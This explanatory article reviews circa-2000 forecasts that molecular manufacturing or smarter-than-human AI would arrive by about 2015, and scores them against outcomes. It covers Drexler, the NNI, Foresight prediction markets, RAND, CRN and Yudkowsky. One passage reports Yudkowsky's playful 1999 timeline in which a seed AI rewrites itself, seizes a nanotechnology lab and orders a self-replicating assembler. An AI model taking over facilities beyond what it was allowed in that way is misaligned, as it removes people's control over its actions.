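# Forecasts made around 2000 that nanotechnology or artificial intelligence would transform the world by 2015, and how they fared

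## What did "nanotechnology" and "artificial intelligence" mean in these forecasts?

Around 2000, a number of engineers, futurists, activists and government officials predicted that nanotechnology or artificial intelligence (AI) would transform the world within a generation, some of them by about 2015. The boldest expected that by then machines would be building everyday goods molecule by molecule, or that computers would be more intelligent than people. Others expected more modest changes, such as a large industry based on very small structures, and some warned that the main results would take twenty years or more. Comparing these forecasts with what happened is not simple, because "nanotechnology" had two quite different meanings and "AI" covered everything from chess programs to minds greater than any human's.

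### Molecular manufacturing

The more ambitious meaning of "nanotechnology" goes back to the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In a 1981 paper, he argued that once chemists could design protein molecules, they could build machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms with atomic precision. He introduced the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

The book's argument starts from a limit of ordinary chemistry. Chemists mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide, so they can't directly control which part of a large molecule reacts. If a molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, stirring in a reagent will seldom replace just the one the chemist wants. Living cells have more control because a ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, adds one building block at a time to a chain, in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler proposed that engineers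 build programmable protein machines that work in a similar way, then use them to make a second generation from materials tougher than protein. These later machines, which he called assemblers, would hold a workpiece, bond a reactive molecule to it at a chosen spot, and repeat.

Assemblers could also build more assemblers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's estimate of how fast. He estimated that a self-copying system (several arms, a tape of instructions, a tape reader and a simple computer) would contain under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. Working at a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Starting from one machine, ten hours would allow 36 doublings and produce 2³⁶ machines, or about 68.7 billion.

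Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), moves from positional errors and heat to gears, bearings and mechanical computers, and then to an example of a complete manufacturing system. The best-known version of such a system is the nanofactory, a desktop machine in which arrays of tiny devices guide reactive molecules into place to make whatever object a data file defines. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists the performance Drexler proposed in *Nanosystems*. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, and the system would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10⁴ seconds (less than three hours).

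Rough arithmetic shows why this scheme needed self-copying. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device doing a million operations a second, each adding one atom, would add 10¹⁰ atoms in 10⁴ seconds, so building the kilogram in that time would take around 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Nobody could make that many one at a time, but a single device and its copies could reach that number in about 52 doublings. Forecasting molecular manufacturing therefore meant forecasting machines that can make more machines, because the process would be impractical at scale without them.

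### Nanoscale technology and the National Nanotechnology Initiative

The other meaning is much broader and became prominent through government funding. Clinton (2000), *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*, announced a US National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) on 21 January 2000. He asked his audience to imagine materials with ten times the strength of steel, the information in the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that find tumours only a few cells in size. He added that some of these goals would take 20 or more years.

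The money was for existing research agencies. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), a fact sheet of the same day, proposed raising federal spending on the field from $270 million to $497 million a year. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, would get the largest share ($217 million), and the rest would go to the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce, NASA, and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies and their advisers were the official forecasters of the period.

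The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), a report that went to Congress that February, uses "nanotechnology" for materials and systems with structures of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) that have new or much better properties because of their size. This definition does not require a machine that places molecules. The report's main example is the read head of a computer's hard disk. Physicists had discovered that the electrical resistance of certain very thin layered films changes sharply in a magnetic field, an effect called giant magnetoresistance. Within ten years, heads based on this effect had completely replaced the older kind, in a market that the Council valued at $34 billion in 1998.

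Whether a forecast in 2000 that nanotechnology would be in everyday use by 2015 would have come true depends on the definition. If it meant nanofactories, it would have been wrong, because in June 2015 GiveWell still described the technology as a proposal, with little consensus on whether it was feasible at all. Nanoscale technology, however, was already in everyday use in 2000, in the disk heads then on sale. The Council also counted chemical catalysts with nanometre-sized pores, the basis of an industry of more than $30 billion a year, though it acknowledged that chemists had developed them without the new nanoscale instruments. Under a definition this broad, nanotechnology was a large industry even without a new invention.

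The term "nanotechnology" is still defined broadly. *Nanotechnology in Action* (2026), a brochure from the NNI, gives as examples transparent sunscreen with nanoscale zinc oxide, tennis balls that hold their pressure longer, stain-resistant fabric and the transistors in AI chips. Some of these products are important, but they have very little bearing on whether Drexler's followers were right.

The officials' idea of nanotechnology still overlapped with Drexler's. Their report's definition opens with "the ability to work at the molecular level, atom by atom", and its list of possible breakthroughs includes making products from the bottom up, out of atoms and molecules. In the White House's prepared text of his speech, Clinton quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had asked decades earlier what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. Drexler's supporters also claimed Feynman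 as a forerunner.

Even "bottom-up" was ambiguous, because it could refer to self-assembly or to building with an assembler. In Physics World's *Industrial revolutions in the 21st century*, a Hewlett-Packard researcher writing at the end of the 1990s described germanium pyramids, 10 nanometres across at the base, that formed on a silicon surface through the forces between the atoms. More than a billion appeared within seconds on a tenth of a square centimetre. In self-assembly of this kind, the chemist sets the conditions and the atoms settle into a pattern, with some unavoidable defects. An assembler was supposed to place each piece deliberately. A reader who saw both described as building from atoms upwards could easily mistake progress in one for progress in the other.

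The people who cared most about molecular manufacturing noticed the problem early. Three groups of them come up repeatedly in the record:

- The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promoted Drexler's programme. Drexler was its chairman when he published *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001) in *Scientific American*. The Foresight Institute's *A better nanotechnology definition* later criticised the NNI for settling on a definition that was mostly about size.
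- The Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would remove the limits of human life. By the day after Clinton's speech one member had called the sugar-cube library the lamest definition of "nano" ever. Wetterau (2000), in *Re: Lamest Definition of Nano - Ever!*, replied that the officials were only out of date, since they had borrowed the idea from Feynman.
- The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which began work in December 2002 to study the risks of molecular manufacturing and prepare policy for it. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nano Tomorrows* complains that people apply the word to anything "sufficiently small and interesting". The Center's own concern was tabletop factories that could build duplicates of themselves in less than a day.

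According to GiveWell, the 2015 federal budget gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative more than $1.5 billion, but there was no focused effort to develop atomically precise manufacturing, GiveWell's preferred term for molecular manufacturing. Someone who saw only the funding totals might have thought governments were paying for nanofactories.

### Human-level AI, seed AI and the Singularity

"Artificial intelligence" was similarly ambiguous. By 2000 engineers already used the term for programs that played chess or recognised speech, and a forecast that such programs would spread by 2015 was almost certain to come true. The forecasters who expected artificial intelligence to transform the world meant something else by the term.

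Most of the forecasters used "artificial intelligence" to mean human-level AI, a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can, but their dates referred to different events. One writer might mean a computer with as much raw processing power as a human brain, and another a program that passes the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and has to tell the machine from a person. Neither is the same as a machine that can do a scientist's or a manager's job, and the three need not arrive in the same year. Fast enough hardware could exist for decades before anyone knew what software to run on it.

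A seed AI is a program that starts out less capable than a person but is good at improving its own design. It rewrites part of itself, the new version is slightly better at rewriting, and the process repeats until the program surpasses its makers. In 2000, the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters founded a non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build one. For the plan to work, the program's ability to find improvements must grow faster than the difficulty of finding them, so that progress accelerates. Otherwise, the program improves for a while and then stalls.

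Forecasters who expected a seed AI to succeed in improving itself would date human-level AI and far-greater-than-human AI close together, perhaps within the same year, while those who expected programmers to improve AI by hand could put them decades apart.

The Singularity here means the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that people expected to follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word in a 1993 essay. He argued that human intelligence had so far set the pace of technical progress, so anything smarter would set a faster pace, and people living before the event could predict little about what would come after it. Some writers used the word more loosely for any period of very fast change, which is much harder to date.

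The same people often forecast both technologies and saw them as connected. Drexler had written that assemblers would make it possible to fit a mechanical computer with a billion bytes of storage into a box a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide. That much computing power would make AI look easier, and a sufficiently clever AI could presumably design the assemblers. A mistake in one set of forecasts could therefore carry over to the other.

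### What makes a forecast checkable

Checking a forecast requires an event, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, and scoring it also requires a probability. Many statements from the period lack at least one of these.

In 1986 Drexler wrote that assemblers and nanotechnology would sweep the world "within ten to fifty years". That window runs from 1996 to 2036, so the absence of assemblers in 2015 does not refute him. The White House wrote that many of its research goals "may take 20 or more years", which almost no outcome could contradict. The Hewlett-Packard researcher expected nanoscale science, information science and molecular biology each to start at least one major industrial revolution within 20 years, but he gave no way to tell when an industrial revolution has started. *Nanosystems* gives performance figures that would be easy to check, such as a machine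 assembling a one-kilogram object in three hours, but it doesn't give a date for them.

A goal in nanotechnology can be defined clearly enough to test. The Foresight Institute offered its Feynman Grand Prize for a working nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale adder (a device that adds numbers), both built to set specifications. An outsider can judge whether a device meets those specifications without deciding what counts as nanotechnology.

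Target dates should be treated separately from forecasts. A group trying to build something often announces when it aims to finish, which may be much earlier than its members expect to. Missing that date is evidence about the plan, but it is weaker evidence about the group's judgement as forecasters, unless they also told people to expect success by then.

When a forecaster did give a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all her forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

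If the imaginary forecaster of 2000 gives an 80% chance that nanotechnology will be in everyday use by 2015, her score depends entirely on how the judge defines "nanotechnology". If it means nanofactories, the event did not happen and she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, much worse than a coin-flipper. If it means nanoscale technology, the event did happen and she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is excellent. A sceptic who said 10% would score 0.01 under the first definition and 0.81 under the second. The judge therefore has to settle the definition before anyone computes a score.

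Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they really think. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *q* and announces *p*. Her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², and calculus shows that this is smallest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. Exaggeration and false modesty both worsen her expected score. We can still learn little from a single score, since an event that a careful forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. We need the average over many forecasts, preferably on unrelated questions, to distinguish skill from luck.

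## Who forecast molecular manufacturing by about 2015, and how sure were they?

Between 1995 and 2008, most people who predicted when molecular manufacturing would arrive chose years from 2005 to 2025, but they differed a lot in how sure they were. Some named a single year and gave no probability. Others bet money on a narrower event, the award of the Feynman Grand Prize, and the prices of those bets can be scored against what happened.

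### Five experts in *Wired*, 1995

In 1995 *Wired* magazine published five researchers' answers to the question of when someone would build an assembler:

- Richard Smalley, a chemist: 2000
- Robert Birge, a chemist: 2005
- J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist: 2010
- K. Eric Drexler: 2015
- Donald Brenner, a materials scientist: 2025

The five forecasts have a mean of 2011 and a median of 2010. Drexler, who had proposed the assembler, gave a later date than three of the other four forecasters. All five dates have now passed, and no one has built an assembler.

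The five probably did not have the same machine in mind. Smalley gave the earliest date, yet by September 2001 he was arguing in *Scientific American* that assemblers of Drexler's kind were physically impossible. *Drexler Smalley Debate*, an account on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes Smalley's conception of nanotechnology as dramatically different from Drexler's and as not including assemblers. He may have changed his mind after 1995, but more likely he was thinking then of something much less demanding, such as an instrument that can pick up a molecule and put it down elsewhere. IBM researchers had already used a microscope's tip to spell out their company's name in xenon atoms, so someone who meant that kind of instrument by "assembler" could reasonably expect one within five years.

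If so, the mean of 2011 averages answers to different questions and deserves little weight as a consensus. The poll also lacks probabilities, so Drexler's 2015 could have been the year by which he thought an assembler more likely than not, or the year by which he was almost certain there would be one.

Few products on the market supported the early dates. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a 1997 article for the *Los Angeles Times*, David Pescovitz wrote that building with individual atoms still had few practical applications. He was a contributing editor at *Wired*, so he was not a hostile outsider.

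### Yudkowsky's dates, 1999–2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 19 at the start of 1999, expected molecular manufacturing soon and dreaded it. He thought that it would lead to weapons worse than nuclear ones, since a country could develop them with less warning and would gain more by striking first. His dates moved around over the next year or so:

- In January 1999 he told the Extropians mailing list that nanotechnology was a wild card, which might arrive at any time or not at all.
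- In March he was more definite. The earliest year for a war fought with nanotechnology was 2003, and his "most realistic" estimate was before 2015. He put humanity's chance of "making it" at 30% or less. One reply on the list preserves this passage, and another reply repeats the dates.
- In an essay that he last revised in 1999, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He believed that Drexler was by then giving a ballpark figure of 2013.

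In the essay, Yudkowsky also recalled a graph in which the smallest piece of material that people could manipulate shrank to the size of an atom in about 2035. He set this later date aside because the graph predated the instruments that could move single atoms.

Ben Garfinkel quotes the essay at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that criticises Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. Garfinkel admits that he picked bad predictions on purpose and that it might be unfair to judge Yudkowsky by an essay he wrote at 20. He still thinks the essay is informative, partly because Yudkowsky had already thought a great deal about the subject.

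Yudkowsky (1999) made the most precise forecast in *The Plan to Singularity*, giving nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a 50% chance by 2012. He started from expert estimates, including Drexler's guess of 2015 in *Wired*, and adjusted for what had happened since. He then moved the 50% date to "2010, or earlier", citing reported breakthroughs and announcements of very large investments.

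These figures are specific enough to score. A 65% chance for 2007–2015 means at least 65% by the end of 2015. Splitting the remaining 35% evenly between the years before 2007 and the years after 2015 raises that to 82.5%. No assembler appeared, so the Brier score for 2015 is 0.65² = 0.42 with the first figure and 0.825² = 0.68 with the second. For 2020, he gave at least 95%, which scores 0.90 or worse. A forecast of 50% for each date would have scored 0.25 both times.

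He called his numbers "Current Rate No Singularity" dates, meaning they assumed that progress would continue at its existing pace and that no smarter-than-human intelligence would speed it up. Nobody created such an intelligence, so the second assumption held. He could perhaps argue that research slowed, but a 95% interval should allow for an ordinary slowdown.

He used the dates to decide how fast he had to work. If nanotechnology might destroy the world by 2010, a seed AI had to come first, so he set a target date of 2010 for his project, with 2005 preferable. He also allowed that progress in both fields might be slower. Assuming an early date was the cautious way to plan, which explains why he aimed for 2005 or 2010, but not why he gave only a 5% chance to everything outside 2002–2020.

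The website Boys Who Cried AI attributes to him the statement that molecular nanotechnology had a greater than 70% chance of arriving between 2003 and 2015. It cites Garfinkel's post, which does not contain the sentence. The statement probably comes from the message of March 1999, which gave 2003 and 2015 as dates for a war and 30% as humanity's chance of survival. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical forum post, reprints more of that message and interprets it as a 70% or greater chance of human extinction from nanotechnology. Neither figure is a probability that the technology would arrive by 2015, though *The Plan to Singularity* does give such probabilities.

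### The Feynman Grand Prize and the people who bet on it

Two entrepreneurs associated with the Foresight Institute, James Von Ehr and Marc Arnold, established the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize in 1996. Hal (1996), in *Feynman Grand Prize comments*, summarised the specifications for an internet discussion group that June. The winner has to build 32 copies of each of two devices:

- a robot arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side (about a thousandth of the width of a human hair) and can position things to within 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom;
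- an adder that fits inside a cube 50 nanometres on a side and adds eight-bit binary numbers, which run from 0 to 255.

A team could win the prize while still far from building a nanofactory, because the devices don't have to produce goods or copy themselves. But anyone who had a nanofactory could presumably make both devices with it. An award by a given date should therefore be more likely than nanofactories by that date, so a forecaster who gave the prize a 40% chance by 2015 should have given nanofactories a lower one.

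The earliest odds come from the Foresight Exchange, a play-money market with no connection to the Foresight Institute. A poster called Hal, apparently the same one, had created a claim there whose final value would rise with the year of the award, from 0 for 2000 to 50 for 2050 and 100 for 2100 or later, or for no award at all. In late 1998 its price implied an award in the early 2020s.

The price looks more cautious than the *Wired* poll partly because it was an average, which the "never" case pulled upwards. Suppose a trader was 90% sure that someone would win in 2014 and thought there was a 10% chance that nobody ever would. She would value the claim at 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 100 = 22.6, which readers of the price would take to mean 2022 or 2023. A price in the low twenties was therefore compatible with expecting someone to win the prize by 2015.

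The Foresight Institute began its own real-money market in 1999 at the annual meeting of its Senior Associates. Only these supporters, who paid for membership, could trade. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) explains that traders bought coupons that paid 100 if a claim turned out true and nothing if it turned out false. Each claim had two prices, the highest anyone was offering for a coupon and the lowest anyone would accept. If a coupon for an award by 2015 stood at 30–40, a trader who thought the chance was 60% should buy at 40, and one who thought it was 10% should sell at 30.

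In July 2000, Chris Hibbert, who helped to run the market, suggested on the Extropians list that Robert Bradbury bet on his forecast. Bradbury had written that he would be very surprised if Mitre, an American research organisation, did not win within three or four years. He replied to Hibbert that he needed most of his pennies for other things, and the economist Robin Hanson asked whether he couldn't spare $20. Hanson was offering to sell the claim for an award by 2010 at 30%, because building 32 copies of each device in ten years seemed to him "quite challenging". A seller at that price profits on average only if the true chance is lower, so the offer implies that Hanson's own estimate was no higher than 30%.

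At the 2000 meeting, someone who was nearly certain of an award by 2015 bought every coupon on sale for less than 90. Other members noticed and quickly bid the prices back down. The table gives the prices after the 1999 meeting and those in the 2000 report, with the squared error of each midpoint.

| Grand Prize awarded by | Price after 1999 meeting | Squared error | Price in 2000 report | Squared error |
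|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 15–18 | 0.027 | 25–30 | 0.076 |
| 2015 | 30–40 | 0.123 | 40–50 | 0.203 |
| 2020 | 60–65 | 0.391 | 65–75 | 0.490 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | 0.18 | | 0.26 |

These errors assume that nobody has won the Grand Prize, and Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes*, a page that lists the winners for 2025, describes it as "yet to be claimed". Although nobody has produced the arm and the adder, the Institute awards smaller Feynman Prizes every year for theory and experiment. Two of their winners, Fraser Stoddart and David Baker, later won Nobel Prizes in Chemistry.

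The 1999 prices did somewhat better than always saying 50%, and the 2000 prices did slightly worse. Neither result means much, because the three claims amount to a single test. If nobody wins by 2020, then nobody has won by 2010 or 2015 either. Had a team won in 2013, the same prices would have scored 0.20 for 1999 and 0.16 for 2000, and the members' growing optimism would have looked like an improvement.

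The market was also very small. Members added $1,300 in total at the 2000 meeting, so one determined buyer could move the prices a long way, at least for a while. Technical glitches had stopped trading in the months after the 1999 meeting. In the prices' favour, the Institute kept the stakes in a fund that followed the S&P 500, so a bet on 2020 did not mean giving up twenty years of investment returns. Without that, people would presumably have offered less for distant claims, whatever they believed.

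Even so, I find the 2015 prices the most interesting numbers of the period, because people who had paid to join an organisation that promoted molecular manufacturing gave the prize less than an even chance of being won by 2015. If I draw a straight line between the midpoints for 2015 and 2020, the chance reaches one half in about 2018 on the 1999 prices and in 2016 on the 2000 prices.

The members also bet on whether someone would use protein synthesis techniques to make reliable computing elements by 2015, a possible early step on the protein design route that Drexler had proposed. The price fell from 81–94 in 1999 to 50–60 in 2000, while the odds on the Grand Prize rose. This suggests to me that the buying spree did more to raise the Grand Prize odds than any laboratory result did, although traders might have come to prefer another route to the prize.

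To score the protein claim, a judge would have to decide what counts as "reliable" and as a "computing element". The 1999 midpoint would score 0.77 if the judge ruled the claim false and 0.02 if true. The 2000 midpoint would score 0.30 if false and 0.20 if true.

Hanson had added a claim that did not depend on any particular machine. It was that the world economy would double in five years by 2030, when a doubling had been taking about 15 years. The price was 30–38 after the 1999 meeting and 25–50 a year later. Doubling between 2025 and 2030 would take growth of nearly 15% a year. Many members evidently thought nanotechnology, AI or something else had a fair chance of changing the whole economy, and that this would take until the late 2020s.

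### RAND's report to the intelligence agencies, 2001

Official forecasters were only somewhat less excited. RAND, a policy research organisation, forecast the state of technology in 2015 for the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the US government. Anton, Silberglitt and Schneider (2001) opened the summary of the resulting report, *The Global Technology Revolution*, by saying that technology would revolutionise life in 2015. They were bold about biology, and thought human lifespans would likely be lengthening markedly faster by then.

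*The Global Technology Revolution* treated molecular manufacturing as a "wild card", its term for a technology that did not yet seem likely to have significant global effects by 2015 but might do so after a breakthrough. It said that research had produced only the most basic, isolated results. It nevertheless considered it "certainly reasonable to expect" that someone could develop a small-scale integrated capability within 15 years, but called large-scale effects by 2015 "uncertain".

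Their forecast is hard to mark because "could be developed" is weaker than "will be developed", and calling an effect uncertain does not show whether it is likely. If a small-scale integrated capability means a working system that assembles objects molecule by molecule, nobody had one by 2016, and the more optimistic half of the judgement was wrong. The forecasters were right not to plan on large effects. They were firmer about neighbouring technologies. They did not anticipate significant effects from molecular computers by 2015, and they considered self-assembly unlikely on a wide scale by then.

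RAND's view matters because its three policy analysts, writing for an intelligence audience, were not campaigning for molecular manufacturing. They thought it was reasonable to expect a small version within 15 years. Drexler's supporters made bolder claims about the consequences and the speed of deployment, but their belief that someone might have a primitive system by about 2015 also appeared outside mailing lists.

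A later timetable, in Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future*, was more cautious. It predicted that researchers would begin to gain expertise with systems of nanostructures around 2010, and that "molecular nanosystems" would come only after 2015–2020. The article describes these as networks of molecules and larger molecular structures, which is much less than a nanofactory.

### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003–2008

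The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small organization, made the firmest public commitment to 2015. WorldChanging's *Revolution in a Box* (2006) describes its founders, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, as a couple of volunteers.

Their earliest forecasts gave a wide range of dates. According to Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix wrote that there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take as little as ten years. The three decades end in 2033, so this forecast could still prove right.

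In the tighter version that people remember, Treder (2005) wrote in *A Time to Prepare* that molecular manufacturing was possible by 2010, likely by 2015 and almost certain by 2020. He made this conditional on the theory being right, and added that no one had yet found a problem with it. Smalley had published his objections more than three years earlier, so Treder must have meant that no one had found a problem he accepted, and the whole forecast depended on that judgement.

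Treder (2006), in *Predicting the Future*, repeated the dates and said that he and Phoenix had solid grounds for them. But he also advised readers to trust predictions less the further ahead they reach, and said that real nanofactories might look and work quite differently from the ones people imagined. He liked the idea of a public registry of predictions.

The Center then moved its dates. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, set the old forecast beside the new one:

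| | Original forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Might become a reality" | by 2010 | by 2010 to 2015 |
| "Likely" (original), "more plausibly" (revised) | by 2015 | by 2015 to 2020 |
| "Almost certainly" | by 2020 | by 2020 to 2025 |

Treder described this as a shift of about five years. Five years had passed since he and Phoenix started, so by his own account the technology was no closer. The revised forecast is also vaguer, because "by 2015 to 2020" doesn't make clear which year is the deadline. Each new range begins at the old date, so an assembler in 2015 would have fit both versions. Even if the later year in each range is the deadline, the revised forecast has also failed, because there was still no nanofactory at the end of 2025.

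Neither version includes a probability. If "likely" means 70% and "almost certainly" means 95%, which is only one plausible reading, the original forecast scores 0.49 for 2015 and 0.90 for 2020. Those scores are about as bad as Yudkowsky's, although the forecast was made several years later, with more evidence available.

Treder presented the revision as good news. He wrote that while the Center had moved its dates back, mainstream scientists had gone from saying "never" to nanofactories to saying "perhaps around 2030 or so", and the two sides were converging. He cited no survey. In June 2015 GiveWell found that the subject was still getting little explicit attention in universities, although research was active in related fields such as DNA nanotechnology. That finding is hard to reconcile with Treder's account of mainstream opinion.

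The date mattered, he wrote, because people might regard the Center's other positions as having only academic interest unless he and Phoenix could show that the matter was urgent. An organisation whose case for action depends on an early date has a reason to be slow to give it up, and a reader in 2006 could have allowed for that. I don't think his remark shows that either of them skewed the estimate, and they published the revision themselves.

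The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology also considered a later arrival for molecular manufacturing. ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution* reports that the Center organised eight fictional scenarios about how events over the following 15 years might affect the technology. The Center called one "A Goal Postponed" and stated that none of the eight was a prediction.

### How sure they were of 2015

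The table lists the main forecasts in date order and gives, where possible, the chance each forecaster assigned to the event happening by 2015.

| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Chance by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Five experts in *Wired* | Assembler | 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015, 2025 | None given; four of the five dates are 2015 or earlier |
| 1998 | Foresight Exchange traders | Grand Prize | Early 2020s, as an average | Can't be derived from the price |
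| 1999–2000 | Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology in Drexler's sense | Even chance by 2012, later "2010, or earlier" | At least 65% |
| 1999 | Foresight Institute members | Grand Prize | Even chance by about 2018 | 30–40% |
| 2000 | Foresight Institute members | Grand Prize | Even chance by about 2016 | 40–50% |
| 2001 | Anton and colleagues | Small-scale capability | "Reasonable to expect" within 15 years | None given |
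| 2003 | Phoenix, in Kurzweil Library | Molecular manufacturing | Within 30 years, perhaps 10 | None given |
| 2005–2006 | Treder | Molecular manufacturing | "Almost certainly" by 2020 | "Likely" |
| 2008 | Treder | Molecular manufacturing | "Almost certainly" by 2020 to 2025 | "More plausibly" by 2015 to 2020 |

The dates cluster between 2010 and 2020, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the forecasters had learned from one another. Yudkowsky adjusted a set of expert guesses that included Drexler's. The members who bet on the Grand Prize had joined an institute that promoted Drexler's programme, and Treder and Phoenix were trying to prepare the world for his nanofactories. If Drexler underestimated the difficulty, most of the others would have made the same mistake.

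The forecasters differed in how confident they were, though. The Foresight Institute's members gave the lowest odds on 2015 in the table. Although they were enthusiasts, and were betting on something easier than a nanofactory, in 2000 they put the odds at somewhat worse than even. Yudkowsky and Treder, who were both urging people to act before it was too late, were considerably surer. With so few forecasters, this difference could easily be chance, and the members' prices might have been different in a larger market.

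## Who forecast smarter-than-human AI by about 2015, and how sure were they?

In an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast smarter-than-human AI for 2020, but his target date was earlier. When he announced the document on a mailing list on 1 January 2000, he wrote: "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." In the text itself he preferred 2005, but added that his target was "not the most likely date". It was his guess at the deadline for building such AI before more destructive technologies arrived.

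### The target and the forecast

The 2020 figure was another of Yudkowsky's "Current Rate No Singularity" dates. In a March 1999 message reprinted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, he had already called 2020 the "most realistic estimate" for a seed AI surpassing people. He gave 2006 as the most optimistic estimate for his own project.

He gave no range or probability for AI in either text. In a humorous dialogue written much later, he excused his younger self by saying that almost nobody in 1999 was putting probability distributions on things. But he had given a 95% range for nanotechnology in *The Plan to Singularity*, just before his single year for AI.

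The target date depended on a large effort that did not yet exist. Yudkowsky thought a private team would probably be too slow, so he wanted to start an industry. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, and companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write and debug. The companies would then contribute their improvements to the shared code. A non-profit would eventually use the result to build a seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

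Yudkowsky estimated that the work needed about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years. The non-profit would begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff if it found a major sponsor. He told potential supporters that even that many might not be enough to reach the Singularity by 2005 or 2010, though they could probably get there with unlimited time.

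He had sometimes been more playful about the date. In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) posted a "hoped-for timeline" in which the Singularity Institute starts its seed AI on 8 January 2008, using spare computing power donated worldwide. At 9 a.m. the program begins completely rewriting itself. At 10 it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement and orders an assembler, which by 11 is copying itself throughout the atmosphere. The Singularity arrives at 2 p.m. The timeline shows how fast he thought events might move once a seed AI worked, but its date is weak evidence of when he expected one to work.

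### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wanted AI early because he expected nanotechnology to come first and destroy the world. His dates for the main technologies, if nobody intervened, were:

- molecular manufacturing: 2010, or earlier
- AI: 2020
- devices worn on the head that raise a person's intelligence: 2020
- useful work from people whose brains had been modified in childhood: 2030
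- uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer: 2040

Each date was conditional on none of the other technologies having arrived, since any of them might speed up the rest. On these figures, molecular manufacturing would arrive about ten years before AI. Yudkowsky expected armies to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could and use them for blackmail or attack. He thought most of the Earth's population would probably be casualties, with a significant chance of human extinction.

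Yudkowsky expected a smarter-than-human mind to be powerful enough to prevent this catastrophe. Creating one in time would mean bringing AI forward by ten to fifteen years, which he considered plausible because AI was relatively easy to invest in and accelerate. He dismissed uploading as a way to create such a mind in time because it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to speed up.

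Yudkowsky judged actions by how much they changed the chances of good and bad futures. By that standard, a project can be worth attempting even if it will probably miss its deadline. In one of his examples, the first action leads to a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of a Singularity, while the second leads to 20% and 45%. Suppose a war is worth 0, a Singularity is worth 1, and a future with neither is worth *r*. The first action is then worth 0.5 + 0.2*r* and the second 0.45 + 0.35*r*, so the second is better whenever *r* is more than one third, even though it makes a Singularity less likely. A planner who reasons this way will choose a target date for its effect on these chances, so the project may be unlikely to meet it.

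He also planned for missing the deadline. If it turned out to be 2005, he wrote, finishing in time was "not impossible, but it's damned tenuous". One fallback was to design survival stations in space before anyone had the weapons. Another was to design a cruder seed AI in advance and run it on the very fast computers that nanotechnology would presumably make possible, so that brute force could make up for its lack of intelligence.

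Like Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted AI to come before nanotechnology. He argued in 2002 that superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond any human's, would help with other risks and shorten the period in which dangerous nanotechnology existed without adequate defences, though he said it had dangers of its own. Hugo de Garis, who like Yudkowsky hoped to build AI, was much more frightened of the machines. In *The Artilect War* he describes wanting to make artificial brains as smart as they can be, and being terrified of what might follow if the work became "too successful".

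The race depended on molecular manufacturing arriving quickly, which did not happen. If Yudkowsky had used a date of 2040 for nanotechnology and kept 2020 for AI, his method would have given him no reason to hurry. His mistaken nanotechnology forecast set the deadline for the AI project, but it did not produce his 2020 forecast for AI, which explicitly left nanotechnology out.

### The Singularity Institute's estimate

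Later in 2000 the target and the forecast became almost the same. The Singularity Institute, by then a few months old, published its "best guess" that its final-stage AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* cites an archived copy of the Institute's website from 17 October 2000 for this estimate, though later writers often date it to 2001.

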